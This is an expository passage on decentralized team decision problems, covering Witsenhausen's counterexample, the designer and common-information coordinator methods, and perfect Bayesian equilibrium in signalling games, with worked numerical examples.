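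Witsenhausen beat every linear pair by having the first controller move the state to $+5$ if it is positive and to $-5$ if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell $+5$ from $-5$ through noise with a standard deviation of 1, and it almost never gets this wrong. Its error adds about 0.00002 to the cost. The first controller's effort costs

$$k^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(5-|x_0|)^2\big] = 2-2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.404.$$

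The controllers can communicate only through the state. Moving the state to send a message incurs little penalty, because each unit of squared movement adds only 0.04 to the objective, whereas each unit of squared error at the end adds 1. A linear strategy can only stretch or shrink the whole range of states, so it cannot open gaps between them wide enough for the noise not to matter.

| What the first controller does ($\sigma=5$, $k=0.2$) | Total cost |
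|---|---|
| Sets the state to zero | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.962 |
| Uses the best linear strategy | 0.960 |
| Moves the state to $+5$ or $-5$ | 0.404 |
| Moves the state to $+3.99$ or $-3.99$ | 0.365 |
| Uses the best known strategy, with several sloped steps | 0.167 |

The levels $\pm 3.99$ are the average positive and negative states, a choice taken from Bansal and Başar's *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (1987). Adding levels saves effort because the first controller doesn't have to move the state as far, but levels that are too close together are hard to tell apart. A slight slope on each step also helps, since the first controller can then move the state a little less. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) shows that strategies of this kind are local optima. Ho wrote in 2008 that people believed the 2001 record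 of 0.1673 to be final. Later searches have lowered it to 0.1669, but nobody has proved a matching lower bound.

The gap can be much larger with other parameters. Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that the best linear strategy can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor than a strategy with steps.

Zhu and Başar also study longer chains, in which each middle controller has to read its predecessor's signal and send a new one with the same action. In a numerical example with three controllers and only linear signalling allowed, they find three local minima. As the initial variance grows, the best of the three changes abruptly at two points. For any number of controllers, if the objective penalizes only effort and the final state, linear signalling loses its advantage over doing nothing as the initial variance goes to infinity.

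### What is still unsolved?

Older accounts call Witsenhausen's problem unsolved, which is now only partly true. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when linear strategies are optimal. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every $k>0$. For larger $\sigma$ they are optimal only if $k$ is at least

$$k_c = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad\text{where } q \in (0,1) \text{ solves } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1.$$

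At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, nearly ten times the standard value of $k$, and it approaches 2 as $\sigma$ grows. Both parts of the result make sense, because there is little room for distinguishable levels when the state varies much less than the noise, and the penalty for moving the state to them is too high when $k$ is large.

Above the threshold, Lu and Li give the optimal pair, which is unique. Below it, every optimal strategy of the first controller is nonlinear. Suppose the first controller moves the state from $x_0$ to $f(x_0)$. If $f(x_0)/x_0$ approached a constant as $x_0$ got farther from zero, the team could lower its cost by moving every state beyond some distant point to a single level, which the second controller could recognise. The ratio therefore never approaches a constant in an optimal strategy, so the strategy can't be written as a formula with finitely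 many pieces, each built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.

Witsenhausen proved that optimal strategies exist at the standard parameters, but nobody can write them down in the usual way. Simple strategies may still come very close to the minimum cost. Lu and Li searched numerically and found improvements over the best linear cost at 39 of 106 points below the boundary and at none of 86 points above it. They caution that such searches can miss gains that come only from very rare states. A rule that tells the members to choose the team optimum is of limited help here, since they cannot state it exactly.

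### If the controllers are opponents

Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2008), keeps the same information but turns the controllers against each other. The second controller still wants to minimise the final squared error. The first now wants that error to be large, though it still pays for moving the state, so it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_2^2 - k^2u_1^2\right].$$

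This game has exactly one equilibrium for every positive $k$, and it is linear. At the standard parameters, the first controller multiplies the state by about 1.034 and the second multiplies its observation by about 0.964. The first gains very little by opposing the second, since the value of the game is about 0.963, compared with 0.962 if the first did nothing.

Başar remarks that the problem is in some sense easier when the two controllers have opposed objectives than when their objectives are aligned. If they are opponents, the first wants to keep the second uncertain about the state. A linear strategy does this because it keeps the state Gaussian, and among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian is the hardest to estimate through Gaussian noise. If they are partners, the first wants the state to be easy to estimate, so it breaks the Gaussian distribution into clusters,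 and there are endless ways to do that.

Mutual best responses are enough in a two-player zero-sum game, though they may not be when the players share an objective. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and a player can take its strategy from any of them, regardless of which one the other player uses.

Signalling does not always make linear strategies suboptimal. In another of Başar's variations, the first controller pays for the size of the signal it sends, and the second tries to estimate the original $x_0$:

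$$\mathbb{E}\left[k^2x_1^2 + (u_2-x_0)^2\right].$$

Linear strategies are optimal in this team. Bansal and Başar proved that this holds whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions, here $x_1$ and $u_2$. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, since expanding $(x_1-u_2)^2$ gives $-2x_1u_2$. The proof for the variation uses information theory. The noise limits how much information a signal of given strength can carry, any given accuracy requires a minimum amount of information, and linear strategies meet both limits exactly.

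But even this well-behaved team has a bad person-by-person optimum, a form of babbling in which the first controller always sends 0 and the second always guesses 0.

### Optimal within a class of strategies

Every team optimum is a person-by-person optimum, provided both are defined over the same set of strategies. Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni (2026), in *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures*, describe a game in which the best result depends on which strategies are allowed. Two players each see a bit, 0 or 1, and answer with a bit. They win if their answers agree, except when both observed bits are 1, in which case their answers must differ. With independent fair bits, the best ordinary strategies win 75% of the time. Players who share a pair of entangled particles and base their answers on measurements of them can win about 85% of the time.

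In this static team, the best strategies that use projective measurements, the textbook kind, are team optima. If one player uses a projective strategy, the other has a best response that is also projective. Baruah and colleagues then make the team dynamic by replacing the second player's independent bit with a noisy signal of whether the first player's answer matched the bit the first player saw.

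Projective strategies can now do worse than ordinary ones. Beyond a sharp threshold in the channel noise, the best projective pairs are not even person-by-person optima, because one player can improve the outcome by switching alone to a strategy outside the class. Other projective pairs are person-by-person optima, but some of these still do worse than ordinary strategies. In Witsenhausen's problem, by contrast, neither controller can improve on the best linear pairs by changing strategy alone, even with a nonlinear strategy.

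## How is a dynamic team solved when its members know different things?

A team that improves one member's strategy at a time can get stuck at a poor person-by-person optimum. To be sure of its best result, it has to choose all the strategies together, from a very large set. Suppose a member sees one new bit each period, remembers every bit and picks one of two actions. In period $t$ its record can take $2^t$ values, so there are $2^{2^t}$ possible rules for that period's action alone, which is 4 rules in the first period, 256 in the third and about 4.3 billion in the fifth.

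A lone agent has just as many rules, but it can use dynamic programming instead of searching through them. The agent replaces its record with its belief about the current state. It starts with the last period and finds the best action and expected payoff for every possible belief. Those payoffs give the value of ending the previous period with each belief, so the agent can use them to find the best actions for that period. It repeats this step back to the first period. Tavafoghi and colleagues note that the work then grows in proportion to the number of periods instead of exponentially.

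The belief can replace the record because it is what Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, call an information state. The agent can compute the belief from what it knows, and, given the current action, the belief predicts the payoff and the next belief as accurately as the whole record would.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

A team has two agents, and $X$ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Agent 1 sees $X$ and plays 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees this action but not $X$, and then guesses $X$. The team gains 1 if the guess is right and loses 0.5 if Agent 1 plays 1.

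Dynamic programming would begin with the last decision, agent 2's guess. But the best guess after agent 1 plays 1 depends on agent 1's rule. It is 1 if agent 1 copies $X$ and 0 if agent 1 plays the opposite. Dynamic programming would choose that rule only after choosing agent 2's guess.

Knowing that agent 1 is playing its part in some team optimum doesn't always help in choosing agent 2's strategy. *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems* (Nayyar and Teneketzis, 2019) gives an example in which $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, agent 1 sees $X$ and plays 0 or 1, and agent 2 sees only that action and has to name the sum of $X$ and that action. In one optimum, agent 1 copies $X$ and agent 2 names twice what it sees. In another, agent 1 plays the opposite of $X$, so the sum is always 1, and agent 2 always names 1. Both pairs give the right answer every time. If the team combines agent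 1's rule from one pair with agent 2's rule from the other, agent 2 is off by 1 every time.

A lone agent needs a belief only about the state, which has a fixed number of possible values. A team member also needs a belief about the other members' private information, because their actions depend on it. This information generally grows every period as members remember more, which makes the problem harder. Members with different information also form different beliefs, so their predictions need not be consistent with one another.

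Mahajan and Mannan work out what a replacement would have to look like. Writing a separate dynamic program for each member, with the others' strategies taken as given, guarantees only a person-by-person optimum. The alternative is a single program for the whole team. Every member has to be able to follow it, so it can use only what they all know. If it chose actions directly from this common knowledge, the members would ignore their private information. It therefore has to choose functions that turn each member's private information into actions.

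### A planner who sees no data

Witsenhausen published a program of this kind in 1973. In it, a designer knows the model and all the probabilities but never sees any data. Before anything happens, the designer picks everyone's rules for period 1, then for period 2, and so on. Because the designer is the only decision-maker, it no longer matters that the members know different things.

The designer keeps track of $\mu_t$, the joint probability distribution of the state and of everything the agents know at time $t$. Once the designer has picked the rules $g_t$ for that period, the next distribution follows by calculation, $\mu_{t+1} = F_t(\mu_t, g_t)$, with nothing left to chance. Dynamic programming then gives

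$$V_t(\mu) = \max_{g_t}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[u_t(X_t, g_t(H_t))\big] + V_{t+1}\big(F_t(\mu, g_t)\big)\Big\}, \qquad V_{T+1} = 0.$$

Here $H_t$ is the combined information of all the agents, though each agent's rule may use only that agent's own part. $V_t(\mu)$ is the most the team can expect from period $t$ onwards if the distribution is $\mu$.

In the guessing problem, if agent 1 copies $X$, the distribution puts probability 0.6 on "$X$ is 0 and the action is 0" and 0.4 on "$X$ is 1 and the action is 1". If agent 1 plays the opposite, it puts 0.6 on "$X$ is 0 and the action is 1" and 0.4 on "$X$ is 1 and the action is 0". The distribution contains everything about the earlier strategies that matters for the last decision, so the designer can find the best of agent 2's four guessing rules for any such distribution. The designer can therefore again solve for the last decision first.

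This approach works for any team whose members act in an order fixed in advance. Witsenhausen did not show that the recursion is well defined when observations and actions vary continuously, but Yüksel (2018) proved this for a version with a different state in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*.

The designer's approach breaks one huge search into a series of smaller ones, but these are still very large. In each period the designer has to choose rules that cover everything an agent might know, and $\mu_t$ is a distribution over records that keep getting longer. The approach is also wasteful when the members share information. Even if they all see the same things, the designer plans for every possible observation at once, while an ordinary dynamic program would treat each case separately.

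### A coordinator who sees what everyone sees

The common information approach removes much of this waste by letting the planner see the information that every member has. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) introduce it in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* with a one-period example. Two members both see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A strategy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of bits a member might see, so each member has $2^4 = 16$ strategies and the team has 256 pairs to compare. Now suppose the planner acts as a coordinator that sees the common bit and tells each member how to respond to its private bit. Each member has four possible responses, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the common bit. The coordinator can treat the two values separately, so it needs to compare only 32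 pairs in total. With three common bits, it would compare 128 pairs instead of about 4.3 billion.

In the dynamic version, the coordinator sees the common information $C_t$ in every period and gives each agent a prescription $\gamma_t^i$, a function that maps the agent's private information $P_t^i$ to its action $A_t^i = \gamma_t^i(P_t^i)$. In the guessing problem, "copy $X$" is a prescription. The coordinator knows each agent's prescription but can't see its private information, so it doesn't know which action the agent will take.

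The coordinator is thus a single agent with a perfect memory, in charge of a system that it only partly observes. The hidden state of that system has to include the agents' private information as well as $X_t$, because both affect what happens next:

$$S_t = (X_t, P_t^1, \dots, P_t^N).$$

The coordinator's belief about this state is the common belief,

$$\pi_t(s) = \mathbb{P}(S_t = s \mid C_t, \gamma_{1:t-1}).$$

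After the agents act, everyone sees a new common observation $z_{t+1}$, and Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

$$\pi_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} \pi_t(s)\, \mathbb{P}(s', z_{t+1} \mid s, \gamma_t)}{\sum_{s, s''} \pi_t(s)\, \mathbb{P}(s'', z_{t+1} \mid s, \gamma_t)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of reaching $s'$ and producing that observation, and the denominator is the total probability of the observation. The formula includes the current prescriptions because they determine what the agents' actions reveal. Earlier prescriptions aren't needed, since $\pi_t$ already reflects them.

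Write $\eta_t(\pi_t, \gamma_t, z_{t+1})$ for this update. The coordinator's Bellman equation, which links the value of a belief in one period to values in the next, is

$$V_t(\pi) = \max_{\gamma^1, \dots, \gamma^N} \mathbb{E}\Big[u_t\big(X_t, \gamma^1(P_t^1), \dots, \gamma^N(P_t^N)\big) + V_{t+1}\big(\eta_t(\pi, \gamma, Z_{t+1})\big) \,\Big|\, \pi, \gamma\Big],$$

again with $V_{T+1} = 0$. A prescription affects the payoff now, which is the first term, and both the state and the belief that the team starts from in the next period, which is the second. Signalling enters through the second term. A prescription that costs something now can still be the best choice if it makes the common belief sharper.

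The solution also shows that the team has an optimal strategy in which each agent $i$ uses only the common belief $\pi_t$ and its own private information $P_t^i$, not the whole common record. Nayyar and colleagues point out that one can't prove this by looking at one member at a time. If another member's strategy uses the whole common record, agent $i$ may need the whole record too, to predict what that member will do. The members can replace the record with the belief without hurting the team's performance if they all do so together.

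The approach settled an old question about the form of optimal strategies in teams that share everything after a delay of $n$ periods. Witsenhausen asserted an answer without proof in 1971. Varaiya and Walrand showed in 1978 that it was true for a delay of one period but false for longer delays. Nayyar (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making in Decentralized Systems*, used the coordinator to prove two results on the form of optimal strategies in these teams.

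### Why no coordinator is needed

The coordinator is fictional and doesn't have to be built. It uses only information that every member has, so each member can do the same calculation, arrive at the same prescriptions and apply its own to its private information. The members don't have to send each other messages, and they don't have to store old prescriptions because they can work them out again from the common record.

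The members still need a shared way to choose between equally good sets of prescriptions. Mahajan and Mannan stress that the method relies on central planning before the start, even though the members act separately afterwards.

The team also loses nothing by following the coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues prove this by matching each set of team strategies with a plan for the coordinator. Under this plan, the coordinator sees $C_t$ and prescribes what the team's strategies would do with each possible piece of private information. If the random events are the same in both systems, the agents take the same first actions, so the next state and observations are the same, and so are the next actions. The expected payoffs are therefore equal. Each coordinator plan can likewise be matched with team strategies that have the same expected payoff, so the coordinator's best plan is a team optimum,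 not just a person-by-person optimum.

The coordinator chooses prescriptions before it sees any private information, so it can only maximise an average over what the members might know. Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Equilibria for games with asymmetric information*, remarks that this is not a problem for a team, because the team wants to maximise that average.

### Solving the guessing problem

In the guessing problem, the coordinator starts with a belief of 0.4 that $X$ is 1. Agent 2 has no private information, so its prescription is simply a guess. If the belief is $\pi$ when agent 2 has to guess, the best guess is right with probability

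$$V_2(\pi) = \max(\pi, 1-\pi).$$

That settles the last period for every belief, whatever agent 1 did. Agent 1 has four deterministic prescriptions:

| Prescription for agent 1 | Belief that $X=1$ after a 0 | Belief that $X=1$ after a 1 | Expected cost | Chance of a right guess | Value to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play $X$ | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Play $1-X$ | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
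| Always play 0 | 0.4 | (never happens) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always play 1 | (never happens) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The team does best when agent 1 plays $X$ and agent 2 guesses that $X$ equals the action it sees. Without the later guess, agent 1 would have no reason to play 1. Playing $X$ costs 0.2 on average, but it raises the chance of a right guess from 0.6 to 1, which is worth 0.4. Playing the opposite of $X$ would tell agent 2 just as much, but agent 1 would then play 1, the costly action, in the more common state.

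Agent 1 can't improve on this by randomising. For any given guessing rule, the team's payoff is linear in agent 1's probabilities of playing 1. The payoff with the best guessing rule is therefore the maximum of several linear functions, which is highest when each probability is 0 or 1, so that agent 1 doesn't randomise.

More generally, suppose playing 1 reduces the payoff by $c$ and $X$ is 1 with probability $\pi$, where $\pi$ is at most 1/2. Copying $X$ then gives an expected payoff of $1-c\pi$ and always playing 0 gives $1-\pi$, so signalling is better whenever $c$ is below 1, however rarely $X$ is 1.

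The problem also has two poor person-by-person optima. In one, agent 1 always plays 0 and agent 2 always guesses 0, which gives the team 0.6. In the other, the agents use the opposite code, which gives 0.7. The coordinator avoids both because it can simultaneously change agent 1's actions and how agent 2 interprets them.

### When silence is a signal

In a longer example from Mahajan and Mannan, two devices share a radio channel. Each can store one packet, and in every period a new packet arrives at each device with probability 0.3. A transmission succeeds only if the channel is idle and the other device is silent. The channel is either idle or busy, and it stays in the same state from one period to the next with probability 0.75. Each attempt lowers the payoff by $c$ and each success raises it by 1, and payoffs count for 10% less with every period of delay. Both devices see who transmitted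 in the last period and, if anyone did, whether the channel was idle, but neither can see whether the other has a packet.

An empty device can't transmit, so the coordinator can choose between only two prescriptions for each device, "send if you have a packet" and "stay silent". The common belief is given by the probabilities that the first device has a packet, that the second has one, and that the channel is busy. Arrivals at the two devices are independent, so neither device has to remember what it stored in the past.

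If a device stays silent when its prescription was to send, both devices learn that it had no packet, so the probability that it has one in the next period is the arrival probability, 0.3. If its prescription was to stay silent, they learn nothing from its silence, and the probability keeps rising, from 0.3 to 0.51 and then to 0.657.

Mahajan and Mannan solved the problem numerically for several costs. At $c=0.3$, the device that is more likely to have a packet gets to send, except in the period right after the channel was busy, when both stay silent. At $c=0.4$, this silence lasts two periods. At $c=0.1$, both devices sometimes have permission to send at once, but only if at least one of them was empty a period earlier, which makes a collision fairly unlikely.

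When $c=0.5$, the best strategy after the devices find the channel busy is to wait a few periods and try again. The chance that the channel is idle climbs back towards 1/2 but never reaches it, so any attempt has a negative expected reward in that period. But if the devices find the channel idle, it is likely to be idle in the next period too, and they can make up the loss then.

### What remains hard

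Choosing functions is much harder than choosing actions. An agent with $m$ actions and $n$ possible values of its private information has $m^n$ prescriptions, and the coordinator has to consider every combination across the agents. If everything is finite, it can check them all, as in the radio example, where each device has only two prescriptions. Beliefs vary continuously, but with finitely many periods the value functions have finitely many linear pieces, so standard algorithms for a single agent with a hidden state apply.

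Sharing information limits the number of prescriptions a member has to consider. For example, if the members share everything after a delay of $n$ periods, the member that sees one bit each period has a private record of at most $n$ bits. The record doesn't need to include its past actions, because the member can work them out from the prescriptions. With a delay of two periods, the member has 16 prescriptions to consider, but with a delay of five it has about 4.3 billion. If the members never share some of what they see, the number generally keeps growing unless they can compress their private information.

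The method also needs the common record to accumulate. Nayyar and colleagues note that the update of the common belief would no longer work if the members lost part of the record over time.

If the members all see the same things, they have no private information, so prescriptions are just actions and the method is ordinary dynamic programming. If they have no common information, the coordinator sees nothing and the method reduces to the designer's approach. The common belief is then an unconditional distribution that depends only on the prescriptions so far. Nayyar and Teneketzis concede that in this case their own decomposition "appears to have limited value", since it mostly restates the original problem one step at a time. A single rule for the coordinator is still optimal, but the distribution it acts on keeps changing, so the members' rules may have to change from period to period even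 if the model stays the same and the horizon is infinite.

In *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, Malikopoulos (2021) reports a dynamic program that optimises over actions instead of functions, using an information state that doesn't depend on anyone's strategy. This is hard to reconcile with the guessing problem. When $X$ is 1, agent 1 should play 1 if agent 2 will interpret a 1 as meaning $X = 1$, and 0 if agent 2 will interpret a 0 that way. One can't find agent 1's best action separately for each value of $X$, because what an action conveys depends on what agent 1 would have done if $X$ had been different.

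Nayyar and Teneketzis extend the approach by counting information as common if every agent that has yet to act knows it. Telsang and colleagues explain that ordinary dynamic programming fails in Witsenhausen's counterexample because the second controller doesn't see what the first one saw. But once the first controller has acted, only the second is left, so whatever it sees is common information in this wider sense. Its best action is then simply to subtract the expected value of the state given its observation. The team still has to choose the first controller's rule as a whole function, and nobody has been able to write down the best one.

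## What goes wrong when agents can change their strategies in private?

The guessing problem becomes a game if agent 1's payoff no longer depends on whether the guess is right. As before, $X$ is 1 with probability 0.4, agent 1 sees $X$ and plays 0 or 1, and agent 2 sees only that action and guesses $X$. Agent 2 earns 1 for a right guess. Agent 1 now earns 1 whenever agent 2 guesses 1, and still loses 0.5 for playing 1. Agent 1 is like a seller who wants buyers to think well of a product, whatever its quality.

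### The team's rule collapses

In the team optimum, agent 1 copies $X$ and agent 2 guesses the action it sees. Agent 1 then gets 0.5 when $X$ is 1 and nothing when $X$ is 0. But if it plays 1 when $X$ is 0, agent 2 guesses 1 and agent 1 gains $1-0.5=0.5$. Agent 1 therefore wants to play 1 in both states. If agent 2 still expects the team's rule, it guesses 1 every time and is right only 40% of the time. It would do better to always guess 0.

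To find the equilibria, let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities that agent 2 guesses 1 after seeing 0 and after seeing 1, respectively. Agent 1 gets $r_0$ on average from playing 0 and $r_1-0.5$ from playing 1. Neither payoff depends on $X$, so agent 1 will act differently in the two states only if it is indifferent between the actions.

In one equilibrium, agent 1 plays 0 in every state, which economists call pooling. The action reveals nothing, so agent 2 still thinks that $X$ is 1 with probability 0.4, and guesses 0. Agent 1 has no reason to switch as long as agent 2 would guess 1 at most half the time after seeing agent 1 play 1. That requires agent 2 to believe, after seeing a 1, that $X=1$ has a probability of at most 1/2. The equilibrium has to specify this belief, because agent 1 never plays 1 and Bayes' rule would divide by the probability of that action, which is zero. Pooling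 on 1 isn't an equilibrium, because agent 2 would still guess 0, and agent 1 would lose 0.5 by playing 1 and get nothing in return.

There is also a range of partly revealing equilibria. Agent 1 plays 1 with probability $q$ when $X$ is 1 and with probability $2q/3$ when $X$ is 0, where $q$ can be anything above 0 and up to 1. After a 1, agent 2 believes that

$$\mathbb{P}(X=1 \mid 1) = \frac{0.4q}{0.4q + 0.6\cdot\frac{2q}{3}} = \frac{1}{2},$$

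so it is willing to guess 1 exactly half the time. After a 0 it guesses 0. Both actions then give agent 1 an expected payoff of 0, so it is willing to randomise.

No other equilibria exist. If agent 1 sometimes plays 1, $r_1$ must be at least 1/2, so the belief after a 1 must be at least 1/2. The beliefs average to 0.4, so the belief after a 0 is below 1/2 and $r_0=0$. Agent 1's indifference then requires $r_1=1/2$, so the belief after a 1 must be exactly 1/2, the only belief at which agent 2 randomises.

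When $q=1$, a 0 proves that $X$ is 0. This happens one time in five, but it doesn't help agent 2, which would have guessed 0 anyway. After a 1, both guesses are equally likely to be right. Always guessing 0 is therefore optimal, and agent 2 is right 60% of the time in every equilibrium.

| | Agent 1's expected payoff | How often agent 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the team's rule | 0.2 | 100% |
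| Agent 1 always plays 1, agent 2 expects the team's rule | 0.5 | 40% |
| Any equilibrium | 0 | 60% |
| Agent 1 publishes its best rule and keeps to it | 0.7 | 60% |

Both agents would be better off under the team's rule than in any equilibrium, but agent 2 can't rely on agent 1 to follow it.

In the last row, agent 1 plays 0 whenever $X$ is 1 and two-thirds of the time when $X$ is 0. Otherwise it plays 1. After a 0, the two values of $X$ are equally likely, so agent 2 is willing to guess 1. The prosecutor's investigation in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example works the same way. Agent 1 gains 1 four times in five and loses 0.5 one time in five, for an average payoff of 0.7. With a private strategy, agent 1 would never accept the loss of 0.5 to reveal that $X$ is 0, so agent 2 could not trust it to follow the rule.

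Honest signalling can survive private changes of strategy if lying loses an agent more than it gains. If playing 1 reduced agent 1's payoff by at least 1 when $X$ is 0, and still by 0.5 when $X$ is 1, copying $X$ would be an equilibrium. In Spence's model of education, for example, a degree can signal ability to an employer because it is harder for less able workers to get one.

### What an agent must plan for

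If agent 1 changes its rule in private, agent 2 still interprets its actions using the prediction $g^*$. Tavafoghi and colleagues give two reasons why this prediction has to cover even events that it rules out. An agent considering a deviation needs to know how the others would respond to those events, and each agent has to prepare its own response in case someone else deviates. In the pooling equilibrium, agent 1 never plays 1 because of what agent 2 would guess if it did.

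A team doesn't need any of this, because its members agree on their strategies in advance and none of them wants to depart from them in private. In the team version of the problem, if agent 1's rule is always to play 0, agent 2's guess after a 1 doesn't affect the team's payoff. Tavafoghi and colleagues point out that a team's strategies are optimal after every event that has positive probability if and only if they maximise the expected payoff from the start. In a game, a strategy can be optimal at the start and still prescribe a foolish action off the path.

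Suppose, for instance, agent 2 also sees $X$. It announces that when $X$ is 1, it will guess 1 only if agent 1 plays 1. Agent 1 then plays 1 when $X$ is 1, to get 0.5 instead of 0, and agent 2 is always right. This is a Nash equilibrium, but agent 1 accepts a lower payoff because of an empty threat. If agent 1 played 0 anyway, agent 2 would still see that $X$ is 1 and would only hurt itself by guessing 0.

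Unreasonable beliefs can have the same effect as empty threats, and they are harder to rule out. In the original game, where agent 2 doesn't see $X$, now let $X$ be 1 with probability 0.6. In one equilibrium, agent 1 always plays 0, agent 2 guesses 1, and agent 1 gets 1, its highest possible payoff. In another, agent 1 always plays 1 and gets only 0.5, because agent 2 would take a 0 as a sign that $X$ is 0. That belief is odd, since agent 1 would gain just as much in either state from playing 0 if agent 2 still guessed 1. But agent 1 never plays 0 in this equilibrium, so the belief is never tested and Bayes' rule doesn't exclude it.

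### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

An equilibrium of a dynamic game must therefore specify beliefs as well as strategies. Game theorists call the pair $(g^*, \mu)$ an assessment, where $g^*$ is the shared prediction and $\mu_t^i(\cdot \mid h_t^i)$ is agent $i$'s belief about the state and the others' private information when agent $i$ knows $h_t^i$. An assessment is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if it satisfies two conditions.

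The condition on strategies is sequential rationality. For every agent $i$, every period $t$ and every $h_t^i$, including those that the prediction rules out,

$$g^{*i}_{t:T} \in \arg\max_{g^i_{t:T}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\,g^i_{t:T},\,g^{*-i}_{t:T}}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} u_\tau^i(X_\tau, A_\tau)\,\Big|\, h_t^i\Big].$$

At every point in the game, agent $i$'s predicted strategy must be optimal from then on, given its belief and the others' predicted strategies. A Nash equilibrium requires this only at the start of the game. Agent 2's threat fails the condition because guessing 0 is not optimal once agent 2 has seen that $X$ is 1.

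The condition on beliefs is consistency. Let $o_{t+1}^i$ stand for everything agent $i$ observes at the start of period $t+1$. Whenever the denominator is positive, the new belief must follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_{t+1}^i(x, p^{-i} \mid h_{t+1}^i) = \frac{\mathbb{P}_\mu^{g^*}(x, p^{-i}, o_{t+1}^i \mid h_t^i, a_t^i)}{\mathbb{P}_\mu^{g^*}(o_{t+1}^i \mid h_t^i, a_t^i)}.$$

The probabilities use the prediction $g^*$. If the denominator is zero, the agent has seen something that had zero probability under the prediction, and it may adopt any belief that is physically possible. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) makes this condition precise using signalling-free beliefs. An agent forms such a belief by treating past actions as fixed in advance, so that they reveal nothing about what anyone knew. If this belief gives a history of states zero probability,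 no strategies could have produced that history, so a consistent belief must also give it zero probability.

After a surprise, the agent revises its belief and immediately resumes updating it by Bayes' rule. It changes its mind about what the others did, but still expects them to follow their predicted strategies in future. This expectation is reasonable because sequential rationality requires those strategies to be optimal from every point onwards.

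The two conditions depend on each other. The best strategy in period $t$ depends on beliefs, which depend on the strategies predicted for earlier periods, and those strategies depend on what the agents expect in period $t$ and after. So in general one has to find the strategies and beliefs for all periods together. A team avoids this problem by working backwards with the common belief and prescriptions, and several groups of researchers have tried to do the same for games.

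### When beliefs do not depend on strategies

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) replaces the team's coordinator with one fictional player for each agent. Each player sees only the common information and picks a prescription for its own agent. The game between these players therefore has no private information. Its Nash equilibria correspond exactly to those of the original game.

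To solve it backwards, they assume that the common belief never depends on anyone's strategy. The prescriptions then drop out of the update:

$$\pi_{t+1} = F_t(\pi_t, z_{t+1}).$$

Nobody can then mislead the others by deviating in private. The procedure works backwards from the last period and sets up a separate one-period game for each possible belief. In each game, the agents know their private information and choose actions, and their payoffs include the payoffs they expect in later periods. If everything is finite, each one-period game has an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one, so the whole game has one too.

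The assumption holds if the agents share all their observations and actions after one period, because they then learn each other's observations directly and don't need to infer them from actions. It generally fails for longer delays, since an action can reveal an observation that is still private. It also holds for delays of any length if the agents share only their observations and nobody's actions affect the state. In an example with two controllers and a one-period delay, the new state is 0 with probability 1/4, 2/5 or 1/2, depending on the last state and actions. The common belief can therefore take only three values after the first period, so there are only three small games to solve per period, however long the full game lasts.

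A companion paper, *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014), applies the approach to linear games with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Under the paper's assumptions, the game has exactly one equilibrium of this form, although it may have other Nash equilibria.

The guessing game violates the assumption, since the belief after agent 1 plays 1 is 1 if agent 1 copies $X$ and 0.4 if it always plays 1. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues explain that their method then fails because the others don't see a private deviation. They still calculate the common belief from the strategy they predicted, so it is now incorrect. The deviator can calculate the correct belief, but must also track the incorrect one because the others act on it. Its best response may depend on both, so a strategy that uses a single common belief may not be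 good enough.

The same problem doesn't arise in a team, because one can first solve the easier problem in which the fictional players see each other's prescriptions, and then observe that they could have worked out the prescriptions themselves. In a game this last step fails. The two versions give the same payoffs if everyone follows the solution, but not if someone deviates, because only visible deviations change the others' beliefs. If agent 2 could see agent 1's prescription in the guessing game, agent 1 would choose the rule that earns it 0.7. But that rule is not an equilibrium when the prescription is hidden.

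### When they do

Ouyang and colleagues allow signalling but restrict who knows what, as do Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*. In both models, everyone sees all the actions, and each agent sees its own local state exactly. Given the actions, the local states evolve independently. These assumptions rule out two firms that each have a noisy estimate of the same demand, because each firm could infer something about the other's estimate from its own.

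These restrictions remove the need for a second belief. The common belief splits into separate beliefs about each agent's local state. If agent $i$ deviates, the others may be wrong about agent $i$'s state, but agent $i$ knows its own state exactly. Its belief about the others is still correct, because it depends only on their strategies and the public record. So if every other agent chooses its actions using only the common belief and its own local state, agent $i$ has a best response that does the same, even after deviating.

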